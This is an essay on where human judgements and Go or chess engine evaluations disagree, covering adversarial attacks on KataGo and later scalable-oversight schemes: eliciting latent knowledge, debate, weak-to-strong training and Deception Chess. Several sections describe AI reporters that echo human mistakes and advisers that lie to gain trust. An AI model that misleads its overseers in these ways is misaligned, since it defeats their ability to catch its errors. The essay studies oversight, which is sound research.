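The best-documented engine error is in Go, where the strongest engines have often rated groups of stones that form a closed loop as safe when those groups were about to be captured. Players judge whether such a group is in danger as they would any other, by counting its liberties and those of the stones around it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program played badly by normal standards and lost to human amateurs. Yet it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which searched 4,096 positions a move, enough to make it far stronger than any human. For most of a typical game, KataGo gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning. It often changed its estimate only one move before it lost a group of stones.

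Anyone who knows the rules can settle this disagreement without an engine by counting liberties. Just before the capture, the group had one liberty left, and one move later its stones came off the board. A reviewer who had written "this group is in atari" would have made a correct partial judgement that contradicted a 99% evaluation of the whole position.

However, the 99% was probably wrong for only part of the game. A group in danger can often still be saved, and a sensible player in KataGo's position might well have saved it and won. Until the group was beyond saving, KataGo's value may have been about right for good play by both sides, and wrong only as a forecast of how KataGo itself would play.

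Wu suspects that information travels around the loop from layer to layer, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to stones already counted. The network would then count the same liberties several times and evaluate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found a related difference in the activations when they compared two positions that differ only by a single stone that breaks the loop. The activations were similar in layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. The same channels changed when KataGo later trained on circular positions. Wang and colleagues caution that the error may not begin in these channels.

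KataGo receives liberty counts as part of its input, so a probe could presumably detect many groups in atari almost perfectly. The value network still misjudged the loops, so a high probe score for liberties would have been misleading reassurance about the evaluation.

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from circular positions. He spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he reported that the newest network evaluated these positions much better. Wang and colleagues' original program won only 5.9% of its games against a network from May 2023, even when that network played without search. But when they trained their program further, it found other loops that KataGo misjudged.

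*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test on later networks. The table includes its results, those of Wang and colleagues, and one figure from *Beyond the Board*. The opposing programs had received different amounts of training, so the rows don't show a trend.

| KataGo network | Positions searched per move | Games lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97 |
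| 2022 | 10 million | 72 |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27 |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |

More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tseng and colleagues also had KataGo and an attacking program take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo network still lost 42% of its games to the final attacker while searching 65,536 positions a move. They then built a Go engine from a transformer, a different type of network, to test whether the usual architecture caused the problem. The transformer engine also misjudged circular groups.

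They conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, which goes slightly further than the evidence. The channels in layer 26 respond to whether a loop is closed, so the network may represent something about loops but evaluate them incorrectly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to change those activations and see whether the value becomes correct.

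No published test seems to cover the networks of 2025 and 2026. KataGo recently added support for transformers, but the earlier result gives little reason to expect that this alone would solve the problem. Shin Jinseo's wins in July 2026 don't settle the question either, because his last game against KataGo was a quiet contest over territory, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

### Ladders and fortresses

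Ladders are an older weakness of Go engines. Even a beginner can follow one across the board, because each move is nearly forced. Yet Wang and colleagues report that many engines misjudged ladders, especially early in the game, even when they searched thousands of positions per move. Playing the ladder out easily settles the disagreement.

In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread started by MikeKyle, one contributor wrote that for most ladders, people only check for stones in a diagonal band six points wide instead of reading the ladder. Another replied that he had never used such a rule. Strong players can agree on whether a ladder works but disagree about how they know, so their labels may be more reliable than their explanations.

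MikeKyle asked what a network should do with a ladder it can't read. Suppose a working ladder gives Black a 90% chance of winning, a failed one gives 10%, and the two are equally common. A network that can't tell them apart minimizes its overall error by answering 50% every time. Its average is correct, but it is wrong by 40 percentage points in every position. A test of whether predicted win rates match results on average would miss this error, but a correct label for each ladder would reveal it.

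Search doesn't fully compensate for the network's weakness at reading ladders. The engine has to solve a ladder again in every line of play where it comes up, while a player reads it once and rereads it only if a relevant stone appears. The patching experiment showed that one channel of Leela Zero registers a distant stone in the ladder's path, but that is only part of what the network needs to read the ladder.

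KataGo addressed this by calculating ladders with ordinary code and giving the network the answer as an input. The original AlphaGo also had inputs of this kind, but DeepMind removed them from AlphaGo Zero to show that it could do without human knowledge. The ladder input has a small drawback in rare positions where a player should play out a ladder that fails, because the forcing moves kill another group on the far side of the board. An engine that receives "this ladder fails" as an input searches such lines less. A correct partial judgement can therefore make an engine worse at exceptions, though KataGo gains far more in ordinary positions than it loses in these.

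People also do well when a simple argument replaces a long search. Wang and colleagues built a Go position in which Black wins by following one rule. Whenever White plays between two of Black's separate groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two groups that are still separate. Eventually Black connects all the groups and captures a large white group. The rule covers every White move, so it proves that Black wins. When KataGo played the position against itself, Black lost 40% of the games, presumably because a single wrong reply loses the game.

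Chess players use similar arguments about fortresses, defensive positions that the stronger side can't break through however much extra material it has. A well-known example is a position that the Penrose Institute published in 2017. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, an advantage of about 29 pawns by the usual count. Engines of the time evaluated the position as winning for Black, but it is a draw.

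White can draw, and the proof is short. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are packed together on the queenside, and none of them has a legal move. Black can move only the three bishops, which are all on dark squares. White's pawns stand on light squares, where the bishops can't attack them. White's king can keep moving diagonally between light squares, so Black can never check it or leave White without a safe move. White only has to avoid taking one of the rooks, because that would let the queen out. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

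An engine that evaluates this position mainly by material is badly wrong, and it must search 100 single moves ahead to reach the draw under the fifty-move rule. The results from 2017 don't show how Stockfish 19 or the current Leela networks evaluate the position. The proof holds regardless of the engine, so a player who understands it can reject any evaluation that has Black winning.

### Problem 120 of the Igo Hatsuyōron

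In other cases both sides were partly right. Many players consider problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron* the hardest Go problem ever composed. Inoue Dōsetsu Inseki, the head of a Japanese Go school, compiled this collection of 183 problems in 1713. In problem 120, large groups race to capture each other across most of the board, and the solver must work out who wins and by how much. The professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group spent 1,000 hours on it, and three amateurs from Germany and Britain later spent many more. By 2019 the best line they had found had Black winning by three points.

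Ordinary engines missed most of the key moves. *Artificial Intelligence and Igo Hatsuyōron 120* (2019), from the amateurs' website Igo Hatsuyôron 120, explains that networks handle large capturing races poorly and had almost certainly never encountered such shapes in training. They also can't learn during a game. After an engine explores a line, its search keeps the value of the result but not the understanding a person would carry over to the next line.

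Wu therefore trained KataGo on this one problem for a week. Jane Street, the trading firm behind the project, reported that about 70% of the training games started from the problem or from positions in the human analysis. KataGo received only the positions, without the researchers' preferred moves or evaluations. Wu also adjusted the points White received as compensation so that KataGo rated each game as roughly even. Otherwise a player far ahead could have wasted points and still won.

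KataGo's evaluations changed repeatedly during the week. For several days it rated one complicated fight as a huge success for Black. As White, it then avoided the whole main line within the first ten moves and often lost by five to ten points, until it found the move that refutes Black's plan. It found the *guzumi*, an ugly-looking move that the amateurs had discovered and that removes three points of White's territory, only in the last few days. A reviewer could correctly call this move bad shape even though it is a good move.

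KataGo eventually confirmed most of the surprising moves that people had found and improved on several others. *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* (Cassandra, 2019) describes the first change to the result, a white atari that works only at move 94 and reduced Black's win from three points to one. After two further discoveries, KataGo's analysis showed White winning by one or two points, depending partly on the scoring rules.

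In February 2022, after KataGo had trained for 11 more months, Igo Hatsuyôron 120 reported that the best line has 205 moves and ends in a win for White by one point. KataGo found this line in less than four months, and the line didn't change during seven more months of attempts to make KataGo explore alternatives. The website says the problem has "potentially" been solved, which seems fair because no exact solver can check the result. KataGo also started many of its games from the human analysis, so its agreement with much of that analysis isn't fully independent.

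The amateurs later found that KataGo misjudged a slightly changed version of the problem. In Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Black's Missing 71st Stone* (2022), they describe removing a trapped black stone from the upper right corner and letting KataGo play the game out against itself. Human analysts can treat the first 76 moves as two long, familiar sequences unrelated to this corner, and study the corner separately. For KataGo, the missing stone created a new whole-board position. It defended the corner with its usual move, which now loses a point, and White won by one. When the amateurs played the first 76 moves for it, KataGo chose the correct defence and White won by three.

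The researchers had repeated the game with different amounts of compensation. Giving White an extra half point should never make the result worse for White, but one such change turned a White win by 1 point into a Black win by 1.5. At least one of those games must have contained a mistake, and this was clear without knowing the correct score.

The experiment also led the researchers to revise one of their own beliefs. The problem has 71 white stones and 70 black ones, and they had long assumed that White had captured a black stone before the problem begins, which would affect the score by a point. While working on the corner, they found that the composer could easily have added a black stone there to make the numbers equal. Since he hadn't, they concluded that no stone was missing and that White had moved first. They credit KataGo with showing this, but an engine's scores can't show what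 a composer intended in 1713, and the conclusion is instead a reasonable inference from how such problems were usually composed.

### When both numbers are right

The two-stone handicap put Shin Jinseo 18.5 points ahead at the start of the last game of his match against KataGo. 观察者网 gives his chance of winning then as 99%, presumably an engine's estimate. Before the match, however, Korean experts had thought that winning one of the three games would be a good result for him. KataGo had won overwhelmingly against other professionals who received the same handicap.

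If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 99%, he would have lost at least one of the three only 3% of the time. He lost the first, after an early move that 강 says he did not expect. But KataGo's value, like AlphaZero's, estimates the chance of winning between two equally strong players, and a KataGo with an 18.5-point lead over another KataGo may well win 99% of the time. The experts were predicting how a human would do against KataGo. Both could be right, so a researcher who counted this as an engine error would be comparing predictions about different matchups.

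A less obvious example comes from McGrath and colleagues' probe for Stockfish 8's total score. Probes are never perfect, and their errors may be random. McGrath and colleagues wanted to know whether the largest ones had something in common. For each test position $n$ they calculated the residual

$$\varepsilon_n=(c_n-\hat c_n)^2$$

where $c_n$ is Stockfish's score and $\hat c_n$ is the probe's prediction from the activations after AlphaZero's tenth layer. They then looked at the positions above the 99.95th percentile, which in a test set of 30,000 means about 15.

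In 12 of these positions, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

Suppose Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's queen in return. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board at that moment and puts White about nine pawns behind, but material is level one move later. If the probe predicts that White is only one pawn behind, the squared residual is $(-9+1)^2=64$, a very large value, even though the prediction is a better guide to the game than the formula's label.

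Stockfish doesn't make a mistake here either, because its search follows a series of captures to the end before applying the formula, so the formula never has to account for a queen that is about to be captured. The gap arises because AlphaZero's search may stop and evaluate a position halfway through an exchange, which means its network has to account for the next capture.

Several details support this explanation. Capturable queens are rare enough in ordinary positions that finding one in all 12 cases is very unlikely to be chance. The activations in the outlying positions also resembled each other. McGrath and colleagues report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried, and that they didn't adjust the cutoff. However, $\hat c_n$ is the probe's output and not AlphaZero's value, so the comparison doesn't show directly how AlphaZero evaluated the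 12 positions. A simple check would be to replace the labels with Stockfish's scores after it has searched through the captures. If the explanation is right, most of these errors should shrink.

McGrath and colleagues expect many other errors to be simple failures of the probe. In those cases, someone who read only the probe's output could wrongly conclude that a player and the network disagreed.

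### Sorting the disagreements

The table sorts the main cases by their most likely cause. Some of these causes are less certain than others. Problem 120 appears twice because people and KataGo each corrected the other.

| Cause | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Move 37, if players thought it was bad | AlphaGo won, but no exact check exists |
| Human error | Black's three-point win in problem 120 | 11 months of further training and human study |
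| Engine error | Circular groups | liberty counts and the capture itself |
| Engine error | Unread ladders | playing the ladder out |
| Engine error | Half-point endgames | exact solver |
| Engine error | Penrose's position, for engines in 2017 | a short proof |
| Engine error | Problem 120 without the corner stone | inconsistent scores, and play from move 77 |
| Different question | Shin's 99% | the value assumes two equal players |
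| Different question | 12 positions with a capturable queen | Stockfish leaves captures to its search |
| Faulty probe (probable) | Chess themes that seem to fade in deep layers | Lomasov and colleagues' probes could read the candidate move |

Nobody chose these cases at random, so counting the rows would not give an error rate for players or engines. Move 37 is famous because it surprised people. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and loops of this kind are very uncommon in normal games, so the 97.3% is almost no evidence of how often KataGo misjudges an ordinary position. Husna and Müller used problems that experts had composed to be hard, and McGrath and colleagues examined the largest 0.05% of their probe's errors.

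To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to draw positions at random from ordinary games and record both the player's judgement and the engine's value before checking either. They would have to use a stronger engine to settle most of the disagreements, and if both engines made the same mistake, the player would be wrongly marked as mistaken.

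## Whether partial human judgements can oversee a machine's evaluation

A beginner who counts liberties can show that KataGo's 99% win estimate is wrong without knowing the correct number. Some AI safety researchers hope that people could similarly oversee systems far more capable than themselves by checking claims small enough to judge. Oversight here means finding serious errors in a machine's evaluations before anyone relies on them. Chess and Go are convenient for testing this because the engines already outplay everyone and people can settle many disputes by playing the position out.

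### The argument and its premises

A strong player can oversee an engine that evaluates whole positions better than they do if three conditions hold. People must judge some local claims reliably, the engine's evaluation must depend on such claims, and checking a sample of them must expose serious errors.

People can judge some local claims reliably. Anyone who knows the rules of Go can count liberties, for example, but so can a short program. Judgements that need an expert are less reliable. When titled chess players chose between two explanations of why a position was good, two of them agreed only 63% of the time. Experts can also share a mistake, and then asking more experts doesn't help. But while a program can list the liberties of every group on the board, an expert notices which group decides the game. Human judgement is fairly safe to rely on for claims that are easy to check once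 someone has picked them out, but it is doubtful on questions of shape or style.

It is harder to show that the evaluation depends on claims of this kind. Thirteen named terms, added together, left at least a quarter of the variation in Stockfish 14.1's neural evaluation unexplained, so a true remark about king safety may have little to do with how the network computed its evaluation. For some purposes, this dependence isn't necessary. A forced checkmate, for example, limits the correct value even if the network doesn't represent it, but few labels are this decisive.

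Random sampling can miss serious errors, which may be rare and concentrated in unusual positions. If one position in 10,000 contains such an error, a random sample of 1,000 will miss them all about 90% of the time. Search can add to the problem, because an engine that picks the highest value from dozens of moves tends to pick positions that it overrates. Overseers can instead use a machine to look for errors. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's trouble with circular groups by training a program to beat it, and people only had to understand what the program had found. Several proposals for oversight also have a machine choose what to check.

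### Knowing everything the best Go bot knows

DanielFilan (2021), in *Challenge*, set the much higher standard of knowing everything that the best Go bot knows about Go. The bot had to be the best available at the time, KataGo, or one equally strong. Someone who succeeded could predict, without running the bot, how it would respond to an opponent who copies its moves. They could also write a new program that plays the same way without copying the network's weights.

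Most replies questioned what it would mean to know all this. One commenter suggested that much of a bot's knowledge might be a weighted sum of 20,000 features that happens to predict who wins. Nothing guarantees that anyone could compress those weights into something a person could learn. Donald Hobson pointed out that two bots trained from different random starting points would often choose different moves while playing equally well. A person could learn the principles of good play from either bot and still not predict its exact moves, because some depend on chance.

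Richard Ngo objected to the word "know". To him, knowing a fact meant having a model from which one can fairly easily extract it. He compared the challenge to turning an athlete's instincts into a list of propositions, and worried that several plans for AI safety relied on very optimistic expectations about understanding networks. DanielFilan replied that success would take a massive, heroic effort and might not be realistic.

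A commenter, Nisan, proposed an easier version, in which nobody holds all the knowledge at once. A system would answer questions about what the bot has learned about any move, position or principle. Nisan also asked whether the bot's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professionals. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas took something like a very short version of that course and improved modestly. The question-answering system would be more useful for oversight, provided its answers reflected what the network represents.

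### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem of building such a system with an AI that guards a diamond. One network predicts what a camera in the vault will show after any series of actions. Some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The network has to account for this to predict the picture, but a person watching the video sees only a safe diamond. The developers therefore train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases that people can label with confidence, and hope it will also be right about complicated ones.

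At least two kinds of reporter would fit the labels. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people are right. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistakes.

A probe on a value network is a simple reporter, and a hypothetical Go example shows how it could go wrong. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first. Reviewers label 10,000 corner groups as alive or dead and get 9,900 right. The other 100 look alive, but the opponent can kill each of them with a 15-move sequence that begins with a sacrifice, and every reviewer misses the sequence. Suppose the network's activations contain both a group's real status and its appearance, meaning the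 features reviewers go by, such as how many eyes it seems to have.

| What the probe reads | Agreement with all 10,000 labels | Agreement without the 100 mistakes | Answer for a new group that reviewers misjudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real status | 99% | 100% | dead |
| Appearance | 100% | 100% | alive |

Training on all the labels favours the probe that reads appearance. If the researchers find and remove the 100 mistakes, both probes fit the remaining labels perfectly, so those labels can't be used to choose between them. Random label noise would at least lower the probe's score, but these errors don't, because the same reviewers also labelled the test set.

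Suppose that in a new position White's corner group looks alive but isn't, and the network gives Black a 90% chance of winning. The probe for appearance classifies the group as alive, as do the reviewers. A researcher could easily conclude that the network also represents the group as alive and overrates Black for some other reason. But the 90% already reflects the killing sequence, and the researcher has checked the network with a probe that reproduces the reviewers' mistake.

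This shows only that such a failure is possible. Self-play does not train a network to represent reviewers' opinions, although the network may well represent the simple features behind them. Some evidence from language models is also encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work on "quirky" models, in which linear probes recovered correct answers from the activations even when the models' outputs were wrong.

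Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest answers. Even if all the feedback during training is correct, the agent may learn to give answers people would evaluate as true instead of honest ones. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't rule out methods that also examine a network's activations. But choosing a probe only for its agreement with labels has the same problem.

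One proposed remedy is to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider plausible. In the Go example, such a reporter would label some doubtful groups dead and others alive according to irrelevant activations, so its answers would vary without becoming more accurate.

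In Go, researchers can also address the problem more directly by collecting groups that reviewers misjudge and whose status an exact solver or a played-out sequence has settled. If they correct the 100 labels in the example, the probe for real status agrees with all 10,000 labels and the probe for appearance with only 9,900. They could also keep such positions as a test set and check whether a finished probe matches the reviewers or the solver. Neither method works for positions that no outside reference can settle, where a reliable probe would be most useful.

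### Debate over a single line

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems compete to convince a human judge. Each system states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge then decides which gave the more useful true information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI safety via debate" uses Go to illustrate how a person could judge a move they don't understand. A novice can't tell whether a move AlphaZero recommends is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, and the two copies can continue to the end of the game, when the novice only has to count the score. With just two sensible moves at each turn, 20 turns allow about a million lines of play, and the correct choice depends on all of them. The novice sees only one line, but it is evidence about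 the others because each player had an incentive to leave it if a better move was available.

The same idea has a mathematical form. Let $H$ be a quick check that the judge can carry out, $q$ the question, $x$ the first debater's statement and $y$ the reply. The first debater can win a debate of two statements if

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

which means that some statement $x$ passes the judge's check whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect debaters and a number of turns that grows polynomially with the question, a judge with such a check can settle any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Wolfe's sums of Go endgames are at least as hard as any of these problems, so in theory a judge could settle very hard questions by checking simple facts.

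"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only to 74.4% otherwise. A chess debater who claims that White is winning should similarly have to commit to a move before the argument starts.

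A single line of play is less informative if the debaters make mistakes. In the Go position that Black wins by a simple connecting rule, a debater who truthfully claimed a win for Black would have lost 40% of the debates because of KataGo's mistakes when playing itself. Two copies of KataGo might also misjudge the same circular group and never play the moves that would expose the error. Irving and colleagues want debaters to train against each other, which should help, although similar training in Tseng and colleagues' experiment still left KataGo vulnerable.

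*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) addresses part of this problem with protocols in which the debater with the correct answer can expect to do better using only limited computation. This guarantee applies only to questions for which someone has found such a protocol. The position with a simple connecting rule seems a promising candidate, since a debater could state the rule and let the opponent try to break it. No one knows such a rule for an ordinary middlegame.

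Most debates would also have to stop before the end of the game, so the judge would need to evaluate the last position. Irving and colleagues worry that people judge arguments by what they already believe. A Go player might reject an ugly but correct move, such as the *guzumi* in problem 120, even after hearing a sound argument for it. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, or finding out which questions people judge well. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also raises doubts about whether truth has an advantage when statements are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are much better at persuasion than they are.

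More recent experiments have measured oversight across gaps in ability, mostly outside chess and Go. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one that is 400 Elo points stronger in general ability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for war games, and all four rates fell for stronger systems. The 400 points don't correspond to a gap in chess ratings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares grading by a weaker judge who only reads the stronger model's answer, questions the model, or also hears a critic. Its results favour debate. This setup is closer to reviewing a chess move than Irving and colleagues' digit experiment is, because the judge sees the whole problem and lacks only the ability to solve it.

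### Weak teachers for strong chess models

Weak supervisors could also provide training labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models from the GPT-4 family in place of human supervisors and larger models from the same family in place of superhuman systems. One task was to find the first move of chess puzzles from Lichess.

The researchers trained a small model on correct solutions and had it label new puzzles, with mistakes. They trained a larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct solutions to see how well it could do. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the weak labels recovered:

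$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles, and the larger model could solve 60% with correct labels but solves only 36% with the supervisor's labels, the larger model has recovered 16 points of the 40-point gap, or 40%.

In the chess experiments, the recovered share exceeded 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, but was close to zero with the weakest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the share fell as the student became larger, whereas on language tasks it rose. Training in steps, through two models of intermediate size, improved the chess results, especially for the largest students.

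Later work tries to use only the labels that are likely to be right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's activations whether its answer to a chess puzzle was correct. The predictor had an AUC of 0.91, and 95% of the labels it selected for training were correct. Across chess, mathematics and general knowledge, students trained on the selected labels often did about as well as students trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. The method needs some problems with known answers, and the predictor became less reliable when the type of task changed. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also leaves out doubtful labels, and uses the strong model's own answers where they appear more likely to be right. It is reasonable to train the model on those answers, but using them to check the same model would be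 circular.

Something similar might work for players' comments. Researchers could record which kinds of claim a player gets right in positions with a known result, and rely only on those kinds elsewhere. But a weak model's label in these experiments is a complete answer, the best move, while a reviewer who calls a group weak leaves most of the answer out. Burns and colleagues also warn that their strong models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level material, so the weak labels may only have needed to bring out knowledge the models already had. An AlphaZero-style engine differs because the results of its games already train its value network, so it needs human labels only for checking, if at all.

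### Weak players and strong advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player wouldn't know which kind was giving the advice. In 2023, members of an online forum tried this with human advisers.

*Deception Chess* reports the first game. The player was rated very roughly 800 to 900 on the US scale, and the three advisers were a few hundred points stronger, rated up to about 1600. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make the player lose. The opponent was a chess program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards assigned a 70% probability to one of the liars being the honest adviser.

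The player concentrated more on the moves than on who was lying, and found it much easier to judge suggestions than to find good moves. This fits the hope that evaluating is easier than generating. But the liars had given mostly good advice to gain trust, and the program collapsed before they could exploit it. One of them invented a danger to the queen to discourage the player from a move that all three advisers liked, and the danger turned out to be real. Later the player rejected a good pawn sacrifice from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious.

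In the second game, a beginner had advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, again one honest and two dishonest. The beginner lost, and the decisive mistake was capturing a rook in the corner, which a dishonest adviser recommended and the honest one called a terrible blunder. Time was short, and the beginner took the rook at once. After the game, the beginner was sure that the adviser who recommended the capture had been lying, and correctly identified the other liar once the organiser explained that there were two. The player in the first game had won while trusting the wrong person. Two games are too few to show how these results depend on the gap in skill.

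*AI debate*, from the same forum, asked readers to judge written arguments between two imaginary AIs, one honest and one deceptive. In the first position, all three readers who announced a choice picked the weaker move, including one with a US rating of 2100. The organiser admitted that the two moves were close in strength. One of the three wrote that they could not rule out hidden traps in lines longer than about three moves.

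In the second position, readers could question both AIs. One reader asked many questions and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive AI, whose move turned an advantage of two pawns for White into a disadvantage of two pawns. The reader never asked the honest AI about the refutation, a simple pawn capture that the deceptive AI had dismissed in its opening statement.

Each AI answered only the questions addressed to it and couldn't attack the other's claims, so this wasn't a full debate. The reader had to guess where the lie was, a job that Irving and colleagues give to the opponent. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites several experiments in which judges were less accurate when questioning a single adviser than when hearing a debate, at least when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

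People can also trust good advice too little. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024), in *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, asked chess players at tournaments in Lebanon to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. The players ignored too much of the advice. Weaker players lost the most by keeping their first answer when the advice was good, so access to experts didn't reduce the gap between weak and strong players as it could have.

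### Vetoing, auditing and certifying

Oversight can mean vetoing a single move, auditing a sample of evaluations, or certifying the whole value function. Human labels must meet very different requirements for each of these tasks.

To veto a move, an overseer needs one true and decisive claim, not an understanding of the whole board, but must rarely object to good moves. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice outside chess, shows how difficult it is to avoid wrong objections. Its participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice had been correct in about two-thirds of those cases. In one of the study's four conditions, they overrode 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the correct advice.

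Suppose a player with the same rates reviewed 10,000 moves by an engine that is right 99% of the time. The player would veto about 35 of the 100 bad moves and about 2,240 of the 9,900 good ones. With a strong engine, a veto based on general disapproval would therefore do far more harm than good. A player should have to support a veto with a forced line or a short proof that others can check.

A veto may also be sensible when the engine's value is correct. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend lines too difficult for most players to follow. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), an AI could suggest moves at only a few points in a person's game. Suggestions that took account of how the person would continue worked better than the objectively best moves, mainly for weak and average players. A player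 who rejects a winning sacrifice because they couldn't handle the attack afterwards may be right to do so in their own game, but they haven't found an error in the engine.

An audit estimates how often an engine is seriously wrong, so it needs randomly chosen positions and judges whose error rates are known. If judges who notice every serious error find none in 3,000 random positions, researchers can be 95% confident that the engine's serious error rate is below about 0.1%. If the judges notice only 40% of serious errors and find none, that upper limit rises to about 0.25%.

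False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose an engine is seriously wrong in 0.1% of positions, and judges catch 40% of these errors but also object to 2% of correct evaluations. In 10,000 positions they would raise about 204 objections, only four of them justified. They would raise about 200 against a perfect engine. The number of objections is therefore almost useless for judging the engine, and researchers would have to check each objection with a solver, a tablebase or a stronger engine. They would also have to check some of the positions the judges approved, to estimate how many errors the judges miss.

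Certifying a value function means showing that it is accurate everywhere, or at least within stated limits. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of local checks by a fallible person justifies accepting a claim. If a claim consists of $J$ requirements and at least one is false, checking one requirement at random exposes an error with probability at least $1/J$. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it after enough checks have passed.

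Suppose a claim gives a value for each of 20 independent regions in a Go endgame. If one value is wrong, 59 random checks bring the chance of missing it below 5%, assuming the checker makes no mistakes. But if the checker wrongly rejects a correct value 2% of the time, a true claim has only about a 30% chance of passing all 59 checks. Checking each region once is better here, although a true claim still fails about a third of the time. A value function for all of Go covers so many positions that a random check has almost no chance of finding a single wrong value.

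Local checks could in principle certify a value function without any human concepts. Let $V(s)$ be the claimed result of position $s$ under perfect play, from 1 for a win to −1 for a loss for the player to move, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. Suppose that $V$ is correct for every finished game and that everywhere else

$$V(s)=\max_a\bigl(-V(s_a)\bigr)$$

In a game that must end, $V$ is then correct everywhere, as one can show by working backwards from the final positions. Each check only compares a few numbers. A beginner could apply a rough version to KataGo's games with circular groups, where its 99% estimate collapsed about a move before the capture. Under perfect evaluation, no move can improve the value for the player who makes it, so a collapse right after the opponent's move shows that the earlier estimate was wrong about the result under perfect play. But there are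 far too many positions to check them all, and real engines' values are estimates that fluctuate even in good play.

Expert labels add very little to this kind of proof. To certify the value through its concepts instead, researchers would need labels for every relevant concept, the correct weight of each, and how the concepts interact. Strong players' comments supply only some of the labels.

### Tasks without a final score

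Go is a good model for debate because every game ends with a score that a novice can count. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that few problems come as two-player games with a winner and a loser. For a long computer program or a policy proposal, someone has to decide what counts as success, and may decide wrongly. In the vault example, the diamond looks safe even in the final picture, whether or not someone has stolen it.

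Researchers can also return to the same Go position a thousand times, change one stone and try again. They can train an attacker that loses thousands of games before it finds a weakness, using up only computing time. Outside games, a serious error may do its damage the first time it occurs, and it may be impossible to reconstruct the situation in which it happened. Oversight that works in chess and Go may therefore depend on advantages that harder domains lack, which also makes any failure of oversight in these games worrying evidence about those domains.

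Games may be harder than language in one respect, because AlphaZero learned without any human data and nothing in its training encouraged it to represent positions as people do. Language models learn from human writing, so they probably represent many human concepts, including concepts of what is true. But learning from human writing could also make it easier for them to learn what a human judge would say, which is the failure that Christiano and colleagues describe.
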